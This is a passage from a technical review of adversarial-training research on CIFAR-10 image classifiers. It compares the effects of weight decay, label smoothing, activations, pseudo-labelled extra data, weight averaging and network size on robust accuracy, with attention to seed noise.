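| Weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁴ | not given as a number | −5.76 |

Most of these comparisons use one run per setting. The only repeated runs in the paper are of TRADES on a WRN-34-10, where five seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.10 points in one set-up and 0.24 in another. With similar variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.34 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point in the table could be noise.

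Label smoothing replaces the training target of 100% for the correct class with, say, 90%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. All eight networks trained with it beat the default, so a small real gain is likely. The best smoothing strength was 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the network. Label smoothing is reputed to mask gradients, so Pang and colleagues also attacked the ResNet-18 versions with 1,000 steps of PGD. At a strength of 0.2, the gain was 0.6 points when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 0.35 points when it maximised the C&W loss. At 0.4, there was a gain of 0.65 points against the cross-entropy attack but a drop of 0.1 points against the C&W attack. Heavy smoothing therefore improves measured robustness mainly against attacks that use the same loss as the training.

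Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, helped the ResNet-18 most with the TRADES loss, adding 1.4 points under AutoAttack. On the larger networks, it added 0.4 to 0.5 points with PGD-AT, while the change with TRADES in eval mode was between −0.4 and +0.1 points. Pang and colleagues infer that smooth activations matter more when a network is small for the task.

Pang and colleagues also tested six other activation functions on the ResNet-18. All six did worse than ReLU under PGD-10, and they suggest that robust networks work better with functions that have no negative outputs. The comparison was not a clean ablation, because four of the functions (ELU, CELU, SELU and Tanh) trained so badly at the default weight decay that the researchers lowered it to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Those four scored 1.5 to 4.5 points below ReLU, which could be due to the activation, the weaker weight decay or both. LeakyReLU, which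 has negative outputs and kept the default weight decay, scored only 0.3 points below ReLU. Stutz and colleagues found that SiLU, which also has negative outputs, did slightly better than ReLU with early stopping.

Warm-up, which gradually raises the learning rate or the permitted perturbation size from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs, had little or no effect. All twelve warm-up runs scored below the default under AutoAttack, mostly by less than 0.4 points. These comparisons are not independent, because the six runs on each network share a single default run. If that default happened to be unusually good, all six would look slightly worse.

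For batch normalisation, Pang and colleagues compared train mode and eval mode on six architectures. Eval mode changed robust accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points, raising it on three architectures and lowering it on three, but it raised clean accuracy on all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. They recommend eval mode for that gain and because, in train mode, the network updates its running averages at every step of the attack, so the averages it later uses for prediction mix half-finished perturbations with finished ones.

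Some methods make the attack weaker early in training. The version that Pang and colleagues tested stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image, and allows one more step starting at each of two later epochs. The network therefore trains on milder perturbations, and its clean accuracy rises by 2 to 4 points. Its robust accuracy falls by at most 1.1 points under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack. An evaluation with PGD-10 alone would therefore have suggested that clean accuracy improved with almost no loss of robustness.

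Changing the batch size lowers robust accuracy most when the learning rate stays at 0.1. On the WRN-34-10, batches of 512 images reduce PGD-10 accuracy to 50.17%, and multiplying the learning rate by four to match brings it back to 55.49%. Weight decay may account for much of this. Batches of 512 mean a quarter as many steps per epoch, so at a fixed learning rate the weights shrink only a quarter as much, as if weight decay were 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ with the usual batches. In the weight-decay table, that value would fall between the rows with accuracies of 49.45% and 52.08%, as 50.17% does. Batches of 256 correspond to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and their accuracy of 52.90% also fits the table. But fewer steps also mean less learning from the gradient, and no experiment in the paper separates the two effects.

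Adam and AdamW, two optimisers that set a separate step size for each weight, damage robustness as much as low weight decay does. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Pang and colleagues report only one starting learning rate for each, 0.0001, with a schedule that suits SGD. Without early stopping, Stutz and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with Adam ending at 42.5% robust accuracy and SGD at 37.2%. Their SGD network reached 45.4% with early stopping, though, so Adam finished ahead only because its robust accuracy declined less late in training.

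### Combining the small gains

If label smoothing and Softplus worked independently, the gain from using both would equal the sum of their separate gains. Pang and colleagues trained enough versions of the WRN-34-10 to check this, all with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

| AutoAttack accuracy, WRN-34-10 | ReLU | Softplus |
|---|---|---|
| No label smoothing | 52.19% | 52.70% |
| Label smoothing 0.1 | 52.74% | 53.01% |
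| Label smoothing 0.2 | 53.00% | 52.91% |

Label smoothing of 0.2 adds 0.81 points to the ReLU network but 0.21 to the Softplus network, an interaction of −0.60. With smoothing of 0.1, the interaction is −0.24. Both negative values fit the paper's remark that the improvements are "not ideally additive". However, seed noise gives these interactions a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5, so the −0.60 is suggestive and the −0.24 could be noise.

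Adding eval mode removes the remaining gain. With Softplus, label smoothing and eval mode together, the WRN-34-10 reaches 52.21% or 52.10% robust accuracy, depending on the strength of the smoothing, compared with 52.19% for the default. The WRN-34-20 reaches 53.23% or 53.26% with the combination and 53.26% with the default. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode and say that mild smoothing and a smooth activation "could be beneficial". Each recommendation has some support alone, but on these two large networks, combining all three adds 0.3 to 0.9 points of clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

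### Retraining TRADES

Pang and colleagues applied the better weight decay to TRADES, a loss from 2019. On a WRN-34-20 in eval mode, increasing weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and changing nothing else raised robust accuracy from 50.59% to 54.39% and clean accuracy from 85.48% to 86.43%. The resulting model exceeded the robust accuracy of every network on the AutoAttack list trained without extra data, the best of which had reached 53.74%.

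The gain over the published TRADES network is smaller than these figures suggest. That network, a WRN-34-10 trained and tested with a radius of 0.031, scores 53.08%. When Pang and colleagues retrained it with its original weight decay, they got 51.85%. With the higher weight decay, five runs averaged 54.28%. The improvement is thus 2.4 points over their retrained version and 1.2 over the published one. Retraining from public code does not always recover the published accuracy, so comparing runs from the same laboratory is safer.

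In eval mode, the effect of network width reversed between the two values of weight decay. The WRN-34-20 was one point less robust than the narrower WRN-34-10 with 2 × 10⁻⁴, but 0.6 points more robust with 5 × 10⁻⁴. Researchers who compared network sizes only at the lower value could have concluded that larger networks are less robust. In train mode, however, the wider network was slightly more robust at both values, so the reversal needs to be confirmed with repeated runs.

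The WRN-34-10 runs in train mode also allow a direct comparison between weight decay and the choice of loss. All four networks use the standard radius of 8/255.

| AutoAttack accuracy, WRN-34-10 | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

Raising the weight decay adds 3.5 points to PGD-AT and 2.9 to TRADES. Switching the loss from PGD-AT to TRADES adds 2.2 points at the lower weight decay and 1.6 at the higher one. Changing a setting that researchers had copied from older code therefore helped more than adopting the best-known new loss. The original PGD-AT network, which has the same architecture and the lower weight decay, scores 44.04% on RobustBench, 4.7 points below the 48.72% in the table. That gap comes from early stopping and any other differences between the two training runs.

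Weight decay matters less in fast adversarial training, which saves time by using fewer epochs and attacks that take less compute. In two such methods, the same increase from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ added 1.1 points (FastAT, 15 epochs) and 1.4 points (FreeAT, 24 epochs).

### Other datasets and other optimisers

All of these experiments use CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not carry over to other datasets. The weight decay value of 5 × 10⁻⁴ does not carry over. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) searched for the best fixed weight decay for PGD-AT on six datasets, choosing checkpoints on a held-out tenth of the training images.

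| Dataset | Network | Best fixed weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | ResNet-18 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Flowers | ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻³ |

The best weight decay values differ by a factor of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, Ghiasi and colleagues saw robust overfitting at low values, while at high values the network could no longer fit the attacked training images. Pang and colleagues' general finding that weight decay needs tuning for robust accuracy is better supported than the specific value they found best.

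Ghiasi and colleagues propose adjusting λ at every step to keep the shrinkage in a constant ratio to the gradient, λ = c‖∇ℓ‖/‖θ‖, where c is tuned instead. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 45.19%, at the best fixed λ, to 50.03%. But Gowal and colleagues had reached 50.80% with the same architecture, plain PGD-AT and fixed weight decay. Ghiasi and colleagues trained on fewer images and chose checkpoints with a weaker attack, PGD-3, which may explain part of their low baseline. Carefully tuning weight decay alone did not produce a strong baseline, and the five-point gain is little evidence of what the adaptive rule would add to a better recipe.

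The CIFAR-100 results show that the best weight decay also depends on the optimiser. With SGD and the best fixed weight decay, 5 × 10⁻⁴, robust accuracy was 22.53%. Replacing SGD with ASAM, an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss, gave 22.55% at the same weight decay, so an ablation at only this setting would have shown almost no benefit from ASAM. A new search with ASAM found a better weight decay, 2.8 × 10⁻³, which raised robust accuracy to 26.38%.

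## More than 150 models from DeepMind

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind tested the ingredients that researchers were promoting as improvements, rather than the mostly ignored settings that Pang and colleagues had studied. They trained more than 150 networks, changing one factor at a time from a fixed baseline, and then combined the factors that had helped. The combined recipe raised the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.74% to 57.20% without extra data and from 59.53% to 65.88% with it. They also published the factors' separate effects, so readers can check how much of the combined gain those effects explain.

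### One baseline in two data settings

The baseline is a WRN-28-10 trained with PGD-AT for 200 epochs, with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The learning rate follows Rice and colleagues' step schedule. During training, PGD takes ten steps of size 2/255.

Gowal and colleagues ran most experiments once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional images. In the second setting, each batch held 512 CIFAR-10 images and 512 additional ones. Training lasted 19,500 steps instead of 78,000, but the batches were eight times as large, so the network processed twice as many images in total.

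Ten runs of the baseline gave a robust accuracy of 50.80% ± 0.23 without extra data and 58.41% ± 0.25 with it. For every other setting, DeepMind trained two networks and reported the one with the higher robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images. A score on so few images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice between two runs of the same recipe is close to random, and each reported figure is roughly as noisy as a single run. Clean accuracy varied much more than robust accuracy, by ± 1.20 points without extra data, so differences of a point or two mean little.

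The final test combines two versions of Auto-PGD, taken from AutoAttack, with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. On two published networks, the combined test's results are within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's.

### Pseudo-labels

The additional photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers gathered automatically by searching the web for about 75,000 words. CIFAR-10 is a small subset that people selected and labelled by hand. The other images have no reliable class labels, so an ordinary classifier supplies labels, which are called pseudo-labels.

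Two groups independently brought pseudo-labels to adversarial training in 2019: Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Their methods share three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without any attack.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label ỹ to each unlabelled image x̃.
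3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, minimising

$$\sum_{i} \ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i, y_i) + w \sum_{j} \ell_{\text{rob}}(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$$

Here ℓ_rob is a loss on attacked images and w is the weight of the additional data. Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss. Uesato and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss of PGD-AT in one variant, which Gowal and colleagues adopted for their baseline.

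The method relies on pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier, which has no robustness of its own but labels about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Carmon and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show why such labels can be enough to train a robust classifier. In the model, images of two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are points x = yμ + ξ in d dimensions, where μ is a fixed vector and ξ is random noise. The learner estimates μ by multiplying each point by its label and averaging the results. It then classifies a new point by the sign of its inner product with the estimate.

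An attacker who may shift every coordinate by ε can exploit the small error that noise leaves in each coordinate of the estimate, and over many dimensions these errors add up. If n₀ labelled points are enough for useful clean accuracy, useful robust accuracy takes more points by a factor of roughly ε²√(d/n₀), which is large when d is large. The additional points don't need true labels, however. With m pseudo-labelled points, the estimate is

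$$\hat\theta = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \tilde{y}_i y_i\Big)\mu + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \tilde{y}_i\,\xi_i$$

Each correct pseudo-label adds μ and each wrong one subtracts it. If 80% are correct, the first term is 0.6μ, which points in the same direction as μ. The second term is averaged noise, which shrinks relative to the first as m grows. Since only the direction of the estimate affects the sign, enough points with imperfect labels produce a robust classifier.

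Experiments on real images agree with the model. On the SVHN house numbers, Carmon and colleagues reached 75.3% accuracy under PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255, using 73,000 labelled images. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and replacing the pseudo-labels with the true ones raised it only to 86.4%. Uesato and colleagues randomly mislabelled some of their additional CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy barely changed when up to 20% of the labels were wrong, and it fell by less than ten points when half of them were. They think the additional images mainly teach the network to keep its prediction stable around each image, which depends little on whether the label is right.

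Adversarial training is still necessary. When Carmon and colleagues used the same additional images for ordinary training, the network had 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

In Gowal and colleagues' baseline, the additional images raise robust accuracy by 7.6 points. The network also processes twice as many images during training, but this doesn't explain the gain. Training for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone processes just as many images and gives 50.16% robust accuracy, slightly less than training for the usual 200 epochs.

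### The amount and mix of additional images

Most of the 80 million images don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so a filter has to pick out the useful ones. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything outside CIFAR-10. They excluded images close to those in the test set and used the classifier's scores to select 50,000 images for each of the ten classes. They found that 100,000 images gave about half the benefit of 500,000.

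Uesato and colleagues, who used a different filter, found that adding more images could reduce robustness. Their WRN-34 reached 53.35% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack with 200,000 additional images but only 48.99% with 500,000. They attribute the drop to irrelevant images in the larger set.

Gowal and colleagues repeated Carmon and colleagues' selection with another classifier and made sets of three sizes, each containing the smaller ones.

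| Additional images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500,000 from Carmon and colleagues | 58.41% |
| 200,000, new selection | 57.29% |
| 500,000, new selection | 59.12% |
| 1 million, new selection | 58.89% |

Gowal and colleagues conclude that 500,000 additional images is the best size and that a million is detrimental. The evidence for the upper limit is weak, because the difference of 0.23 points is no larger than the variation between random seeds. The result also depends on the mix of images in each batch. Batches are usually half CIFAR-10 images and half additional ones, so with 500,000 additional images, the network sees each CIFAR-10 image ten times as often as each additional one. Gowal and colleagues varied this mix, using the additional images from Carmon and colleagues.

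| Share of additional images in each batch | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51.79% |
| 30% | 56.58% |
| 50% | 58.41% |
| 60% | 59.04% |
| 70% | 59.36% |
| 80% | 59.13% |
| 90% | 58.06% |

Raising the share from 50% to 70% adds 0.95 points. With the set of a million images, the same change adds 1.32 points, for a result of about 60.2%. This is higher than any reported result with 500,000 images on the same baseline, though Gowal and colleagues did not report the new set of 500,000 at a share of 70%. An ablation of quantity at a fixed half-and-half mix therefore understated the benefit of the larger set.

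The choice of images also matters. The new selection of 500,000 beats the older one by 0.71 points, nearly three times the seed noise. DeepMind did not release its selection. According to the documentation of *adversarial robustness pytorch*, an independent reimplementation, users should therefore expect robust accuracy about half a point below the published figure. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues later replaced collected photographs with generated images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*.

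### The loss and the attack during training

The attack used during training in PGD-AT and TRADES can maximise a quantity other than the training loss. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with each method, using three different attacks in turn. The first maximises cross-entropy, the second maximises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions, and the third maximises the margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. They tested the networks with PGD-40, which also maximised the margin loss, and with their stronger set of attacks.

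| Loss | Attack in training | PGD-40, no extra data | Strong attacks, no extra data | PGD-40, extra data | Strong attacks, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | cross-entropy (standard) | 53.87% | 50.80% | 61.46% | 58.41% |
| PGD-AT | KL divergence | 50.67% | 48.53% | 59.49% | 56.89% |
| PGD-AT | margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 61.53% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 61.25% | 58.98% |
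| TRADES | KL divergence (standard) | 53.85% | 51.91% | 61.11% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 61.37% | 57.82% |

Under PGD-40, the networks trained with the margin attack appear most robust with either loss and in either data setting. Under the strong attacks, PGD-AT with the margin attack loses about six points and falls two to three points below the standard version. These networks have learned to resist the specific attack used in training, which is a moderate form of gradient masking.

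Without extra data, TRADES beats PGD-AT by about one point of robust accuracy, and pairing it with the cross-entropy attack adds another 0.85 points. With extra data, however, that pairing lowers robust accuracy by 0.47 points. Gowal and colleagues kept the standard version of TRADES for their final recipe.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduced MART, whose loss treats misclassified images differently because an adversarial example is only defined for an image that the network classifies correctly. The MART network whose accuracy fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under stronger attacks was a WRN-70-16 trained with extra data. Gowal and colleagues' best network of the same size, trained with TRADES, scored 67.16% under PGD-40 and 65.87% under the stronger attacks. A researcher testing only with PGD would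 have rated the MART network about four points higher, although it is about five points less robust under the stronger attacks.

A stronger attack during training helps, with diminishing returns:

| PGD steps in training | No extra data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

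Each training step needs one gradient computation per attack step and one more to update the weights, so going from 10 to 16 attack steps increases the computation by about 55% for a gain of half a point. Enlarging the network is a better use of the extra computation.

### Width and depth

Earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 had varied either a network's width or its depth. Gowal and colleagues varied both, training twelve Wide ResNets with the baseline recipe. Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy without and with extra data.

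| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network beats the smallest by 2.4 points without extra data and 2.7 with it. Averaged over the four depths, doubling the width from 10 to 20 adds 1.3 points without extra data and 1.8 with it. Averaged over the three widths, going from 28 to 46 layers adds 1.2 points without extra data and 1.0 with it.

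Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the number of weights, while increasing its depth from 28 to 46 layers adds about three quarters. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 are nearly equal in size, and each trains in about five hours on DeepMind's hardware. The deeper WRN-46-15 has 0.96 points higher robust accuracy without extra data and 0.66 points higher with it.

Individual results are less reliable than these averages. At 34 layers without extra data, increasing the width factor from 10 to 15 makes no difference, but increasing it from 15 to 20 adds 1.8 points. The networks' design gives no reason to expect such a jump, so the WRN-34-20 result may be partly luck. Networks of the same width with 28 and 40 layers average 52.5%, which suggests that the WRN-34-20's true advantage over the baseline is closer to 1.7 points than the measured 2.1.

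### Weight averaging

Ordinary training ends with the weights from a single step. Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, θ′, that follows the trained weights θ with a delay. After every training step the program computes

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

and it uses θ′ for testing. Training itself continues from θ and is unaffected. Expanding the formula shows that the weights from k steps ago enter the average with a factor of (1 − τ)τᵏ, so the average mainly covers the last 1/(1 − τ) steps. The cost is one extra copy of the weights and a negligible amount of computation.

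| Decay rate τ | Steps covered | No extra data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| no averaging | | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.975 | 40 | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Without extra data, averaging weights over 200 to 1,000 steps adds 1.3 to 1.5 points of robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues quote the 1.41-point gain at τ = 0.999. The three longest averages all help, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular value of τ. With extra data, the best gain is only 0.73 points, at a single value of τ, and averaging over 1,000 steps lowers robust accuracy by more than a point. The training run with extra data is shorter, which may explain this difference. A thousand steps are 5% of training with extra data and 1.3% without, so the same τ includes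 weights from relatively earlier in training.

The training curves suggest that averaging helps partly because it prolongs the peak in robust accuracy. Without averaging, the peak comes soon after a drop in the learning rate and is brief, so early stopping can miss the best checkpoint. The averaged network reaches a higher peak and stays near it for about 25 epochs. It also reaches about 50% robust accuracy under PGD-40 early in training, before the learning rate drops. In ordinary training, averaged weights tend to lie in flatter regions of the loss and to behave like an ensemble of networks. Gowal and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues found the same benefit at the same time and attributed it to flatness.

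### Activation functions

Experiments on ImageNet by Xie and colleagues had suggested that smooth activation functions make networks more robust because they give the attack and the training step better gradients. Gowal and colleagues replaced ReLU in the baseline with five other functions, four of them smooth or nearly so. The fifth, leaky ReLU, has the same kink as ReLU but shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

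| Activation | No extra data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| SiLU | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| GELU | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| Softplus | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | 49.20% | 56.48% |

SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies its input by a smooth step, giving x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It performs best in both settings, with gains of 0.60 and 1.13 points. (The paper's text gives the smaller gain as 0.8, but its results table supports 0.60.) The results don't support smoothness as the general explanation, since Softplus is smooth and does slightly worse than ReLU.

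GELU is a useful check because its curve is very similar to SiLU's. With extra data, both functions gain about a point over ReLU, which suggests the effect is real. Without extra data, GELU performs the same as ReLU, so SiLU's gain of 0.60 could be partly luck.

ELU loses 1.6 to 1.9 points even with the weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ in Gowal and colleagues' baseline. This suggests that the lower weight decay in Pang and colleagues' test was not the only reason ELU scored poorly there.

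### Schedule, batch size, augmentation and label smoothing

The remaining experiments produced more losses than gains. The table gives changes from the baseline in percentage points.

| Change | No extra data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decline of the learning rate | −3.31 | −0.54 |
| Exponential decline of the learning rate | −3.07 | −1.85 |
| Half as many epochs | −0.91 | −1.04 |
| Twice as many epochs | −0.64 | −1.43 |
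| Batches of 128 | baseline | −1.70 |
| Batches of 256 | −0.06 | −0.84 |
| Batches of 512 | +0.88 | −0.66 |
| Batches of 1,024 | −0.20 | baseline |
| AutoAugment | −0.43 | −1.84 |
| RandAugment | −3.43 | −5.93 |
| AugMix | −0.68 | −1.79 |
| Turning a fifth of the images grey | +0.69 | +0.29 |
| Turning a fifth grey, with strong colour changes | −1.29 | −1.21 |
| Label smoothing of CIFAR-10 labels, 0.01 to 0.2 | −0.54 to +0.45 | −0.07 to +0.48 |
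| Label smoothing of pseudo-labels, 0.01 to 0.2 | not applicable | −0.76 to −0.31 |

The effect of the cosine schedule depends on the baseline. In the plain recipe, it lowers robust accuracy by over three points. On a WRN-70-16 with extra data and weight averaging, that loss disappears, and the cosine schedule beats the schedule with sudden drops by 0.24 points, which is within seed noise. A smooth schedule lacks the sharp peak that early stopping exploits, and weight averaging makes that peak less important.

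AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix apply random combinations of image changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Gowal and colleagues used the default settings, which other researchers had tuned for ordinary training, mostly on ImageNet. All three methods lowered robust accuracy, though later work found that some forms of augmentation raise it when combined with weight averaging. A weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ again worked well. Without extra data, lowering it to 1 × 10⁻⁴ reduced robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with the 5.8 points that Pang and colleagues measured on a WRN-34-10.

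### Which effects exceed seed noise

If the spread of 0.23 points is a standard deviation, the difference between one run and the average of the ten baseline runs has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Differences below half a point are then hard to distinguish from chance. Without extra data, the differences for Leaky ReLU, GELU, Softplus, AutoAugment, batches of 256 and 1,024, and nearly all the label-smoothing results are that small. The gain from 16 attack steps is borderline, but it appears both with and without extra data and fits the trend at smaller numbers of steps.

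Some differences above half a point are probably chance too. Gowal and colleagues compared 67 settings with the baseline trained without extra data. Even if none had any effect, about three would differ from it by more than twice the standard deviation. The gain of 0.88 points from batches of 512 may be one of them. It is well above the noise, but batches of 256 and 1,024 show no gain, and a real effect would probably change more gradually with batch size. Pang and colleagues also found no benefit from batches of 512, even with a scaled learning rate. The comparison isn't exact, because they scaled the rate to 0.4 and Gowal and colleagues scaled it to 0.2.

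The evidence for TRADES, larger networks and weight averaging is much stronger. Each improves robustness by at least a point without extra data and also helps with extra data. The gains from larger networks and weight averaging also appear at neighbouring settings.

### Disagreements over label smoothing and Softplus

Pang and colleagues recommend mild label smoothing, which added 0.5 to 0.8 points to their WRN-34-10. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments without extra data, the five smoothing strengths average 50.84%, practically the same as the baseline's 50.80%. Results also vary sharply between neighbouring strengths, from −0.54 points at 0.1 to +0.45 at 0.2.

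Gowal and colleagues have the better baseline because they used ten runs instead of one. An unlucky default run could explain Pang and colleagues' gain on the WRN-34-10, but they saw a similar gain on a ResNet-18 with its own default run. For bad luck to explain both gains, both default runs would have to be about half a point too low. Pang and colleagues also stopped training ten epochs after the first drop in the learning rate, while Gowal and colleagues trained for another hundred. Label smoothing may help with only one of these schedules, but no experiment has tested this directly. The evidence is clearer for pseudo-labels, where all five smoothing strengths lowered robust accuracy, although Gowal and colleagues had expected smoothing to compensate for wrong pseudo-labels.

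For Softplus, Pang and colleagues measured gains of 0.4 to 0.5 points on large networks trained with PGD-AT, while Gowal and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 points without extra data and 0.6 with it. The two groups may have tested different functions. Softplus has a sharpness parameter b:

$$\text{Softplus}_b(x) = \frac{1}{b}\log\big(1+e^{bx}\big)$$

At b = 1 the curve bends gently and gives 0.69 for an input of zero, where ReLU gives zero. It approaches ReLU as b grows. Pang and colleagues used the activation hyperparameters that Xie and colleagues had recommended for ImageNet, whereas Gowal and colleagues mention no such adjustment. Without extra data, the disagreement of about 0.7 points is also less than twice its likely standard deviation. Neither group found an effect large enough to contribute much to the rise in robust accuracy on the leaderboard.

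### Adding up the separate gains

The final recipe combines TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a larger network, plus a batch size of 512 when there is no extra data. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-34-20 with all five changes and also measured each change separately on the baseline. The sum below is calculated from their published figures.

| Change to the baseline, no extra data | Gain in points |
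|---|---|
| TRADES | 1.11 |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 |
| SiLU | 0.60 |
| Batches of 512 | 0.88 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2.11 |
| Sum of the separate gains | 6.11 |
| Measured gain of the combined recipe (50.80% to 56.82%) | 6.02 |

The sum is within 0.1 points of the measured gain, as it would be if each ingredient worked independently. But this is limited evidence of independence, because large positive and negative interactions could cancel out. Five ingredients, each present or absent, make 32 recipes, and Gowal and colleagues report seven of them: the baseline, the five single changes and the full combination. The difference between 6.02 and 6.11 gives only the total of the 26 interactions, ten between pairs of ingredients and 16 among larger groups. Measuring each interaction would require the other 25 recipes.

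The close match between the sum of the separate gains and the measured combined gain is also partly a coincidence, because of seed noise. The comparison involves six networks and counts the baseline four times, so the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with a total interaction of one point in either direction. If the gain from batches of 512 was luck, the separate gains sum to 5.23 points, which is less than the measured combined gain. The data do rule out a heavy overlap, such as one that removes half of the separate gains when the ingredients are combined.

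With extra data, the combined recipe also uses a cosine schedule, the new selection of images and batches with 70% additional images. It raises the WRN-28-10 from 58.41% to 62.76%, a gain of 4.35 points. The separate gains are 1.04 for TRADES, 0.73 for weight averaging, 1.13 for SiLU, 0.95 for the batch mix and 0.71 for the new images (measured with 500,000). They sum to 4.56, or to 4.02 with the loss from the cosine schedule included, so the measured gain lies between the two sums.

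Replacing the WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16 in this recipe raises robust accuracy by another 3.11 points, to 65.87%. That is slightly more than the 2.73 points the biggest network gained in the plain recipe, so size still helps with all the other ingredients in place. Network size therefore accounts for about half of the advance over Carmon and colleagues' network, which was also a WRN-28-10. Without extra data, nearly all of the advance over the previous best network came from changes in training, because that network was already a WRN-34-20, and going from that size to a WRN-70-16 added only 0.3 points to the combined recipe.

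Extra data remained about as useful with better training and a larger network. In the baseline, the images from Carmon and colleagues add 7.6 points. In the combined recipe on a WRN-70-16, they raise robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.06%, or 7.9 points, and the new selection adds 0.8 more. The extra data contributes more than the 6.3 points that the full recipe gains on a WRN-70-16 without it.

Gowal and colleagues also applied the recipe to other datasets without retuning it. On CIFAR-100 it raised the best known robust accuracy without extra data from 18.95% to 30.03%, but the earlier record was set by a ResNet-18, so a large part of that gain may come from using a larger network. The SVHN comparison is fairer because Gowal and colleagues trained both networks, and both are WRN-28-10s. PGD-AT with early stopping reached 50.08% robust accuracy and the combined recipe reached 56.83%, a gain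 of 6.8 points. Under PGD-40 the gain was only 2.4 points, because that attack overstated the robustness of the PGD-AT network by almost eight points.

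## When data augmentation helps

By the end of 2020, three research groups had found stronger data augmentation of little use in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues saw no clear gain from Cutout or mixup, and Gowal and colleagues saw losses from learned and random augmentation policies. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, repeated the Cutout and mixup comparison on an 18-layer network and again found no improvement over early stopping. These results were puzzling because the same methods work well in ordinary training, and the gains from additional photographs had shown that more varied images can help.

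In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues traced data augmentation's failures to the absence of weight averaging. In their experiments, the augmentation CutMix lowered robust accuracy by about one point without weight averaging and raised it by three points with averaging. They later expanded this part of the preprint, which also covers generated images, into a conference paper, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021).

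### Why averaging needs robust checkpoints

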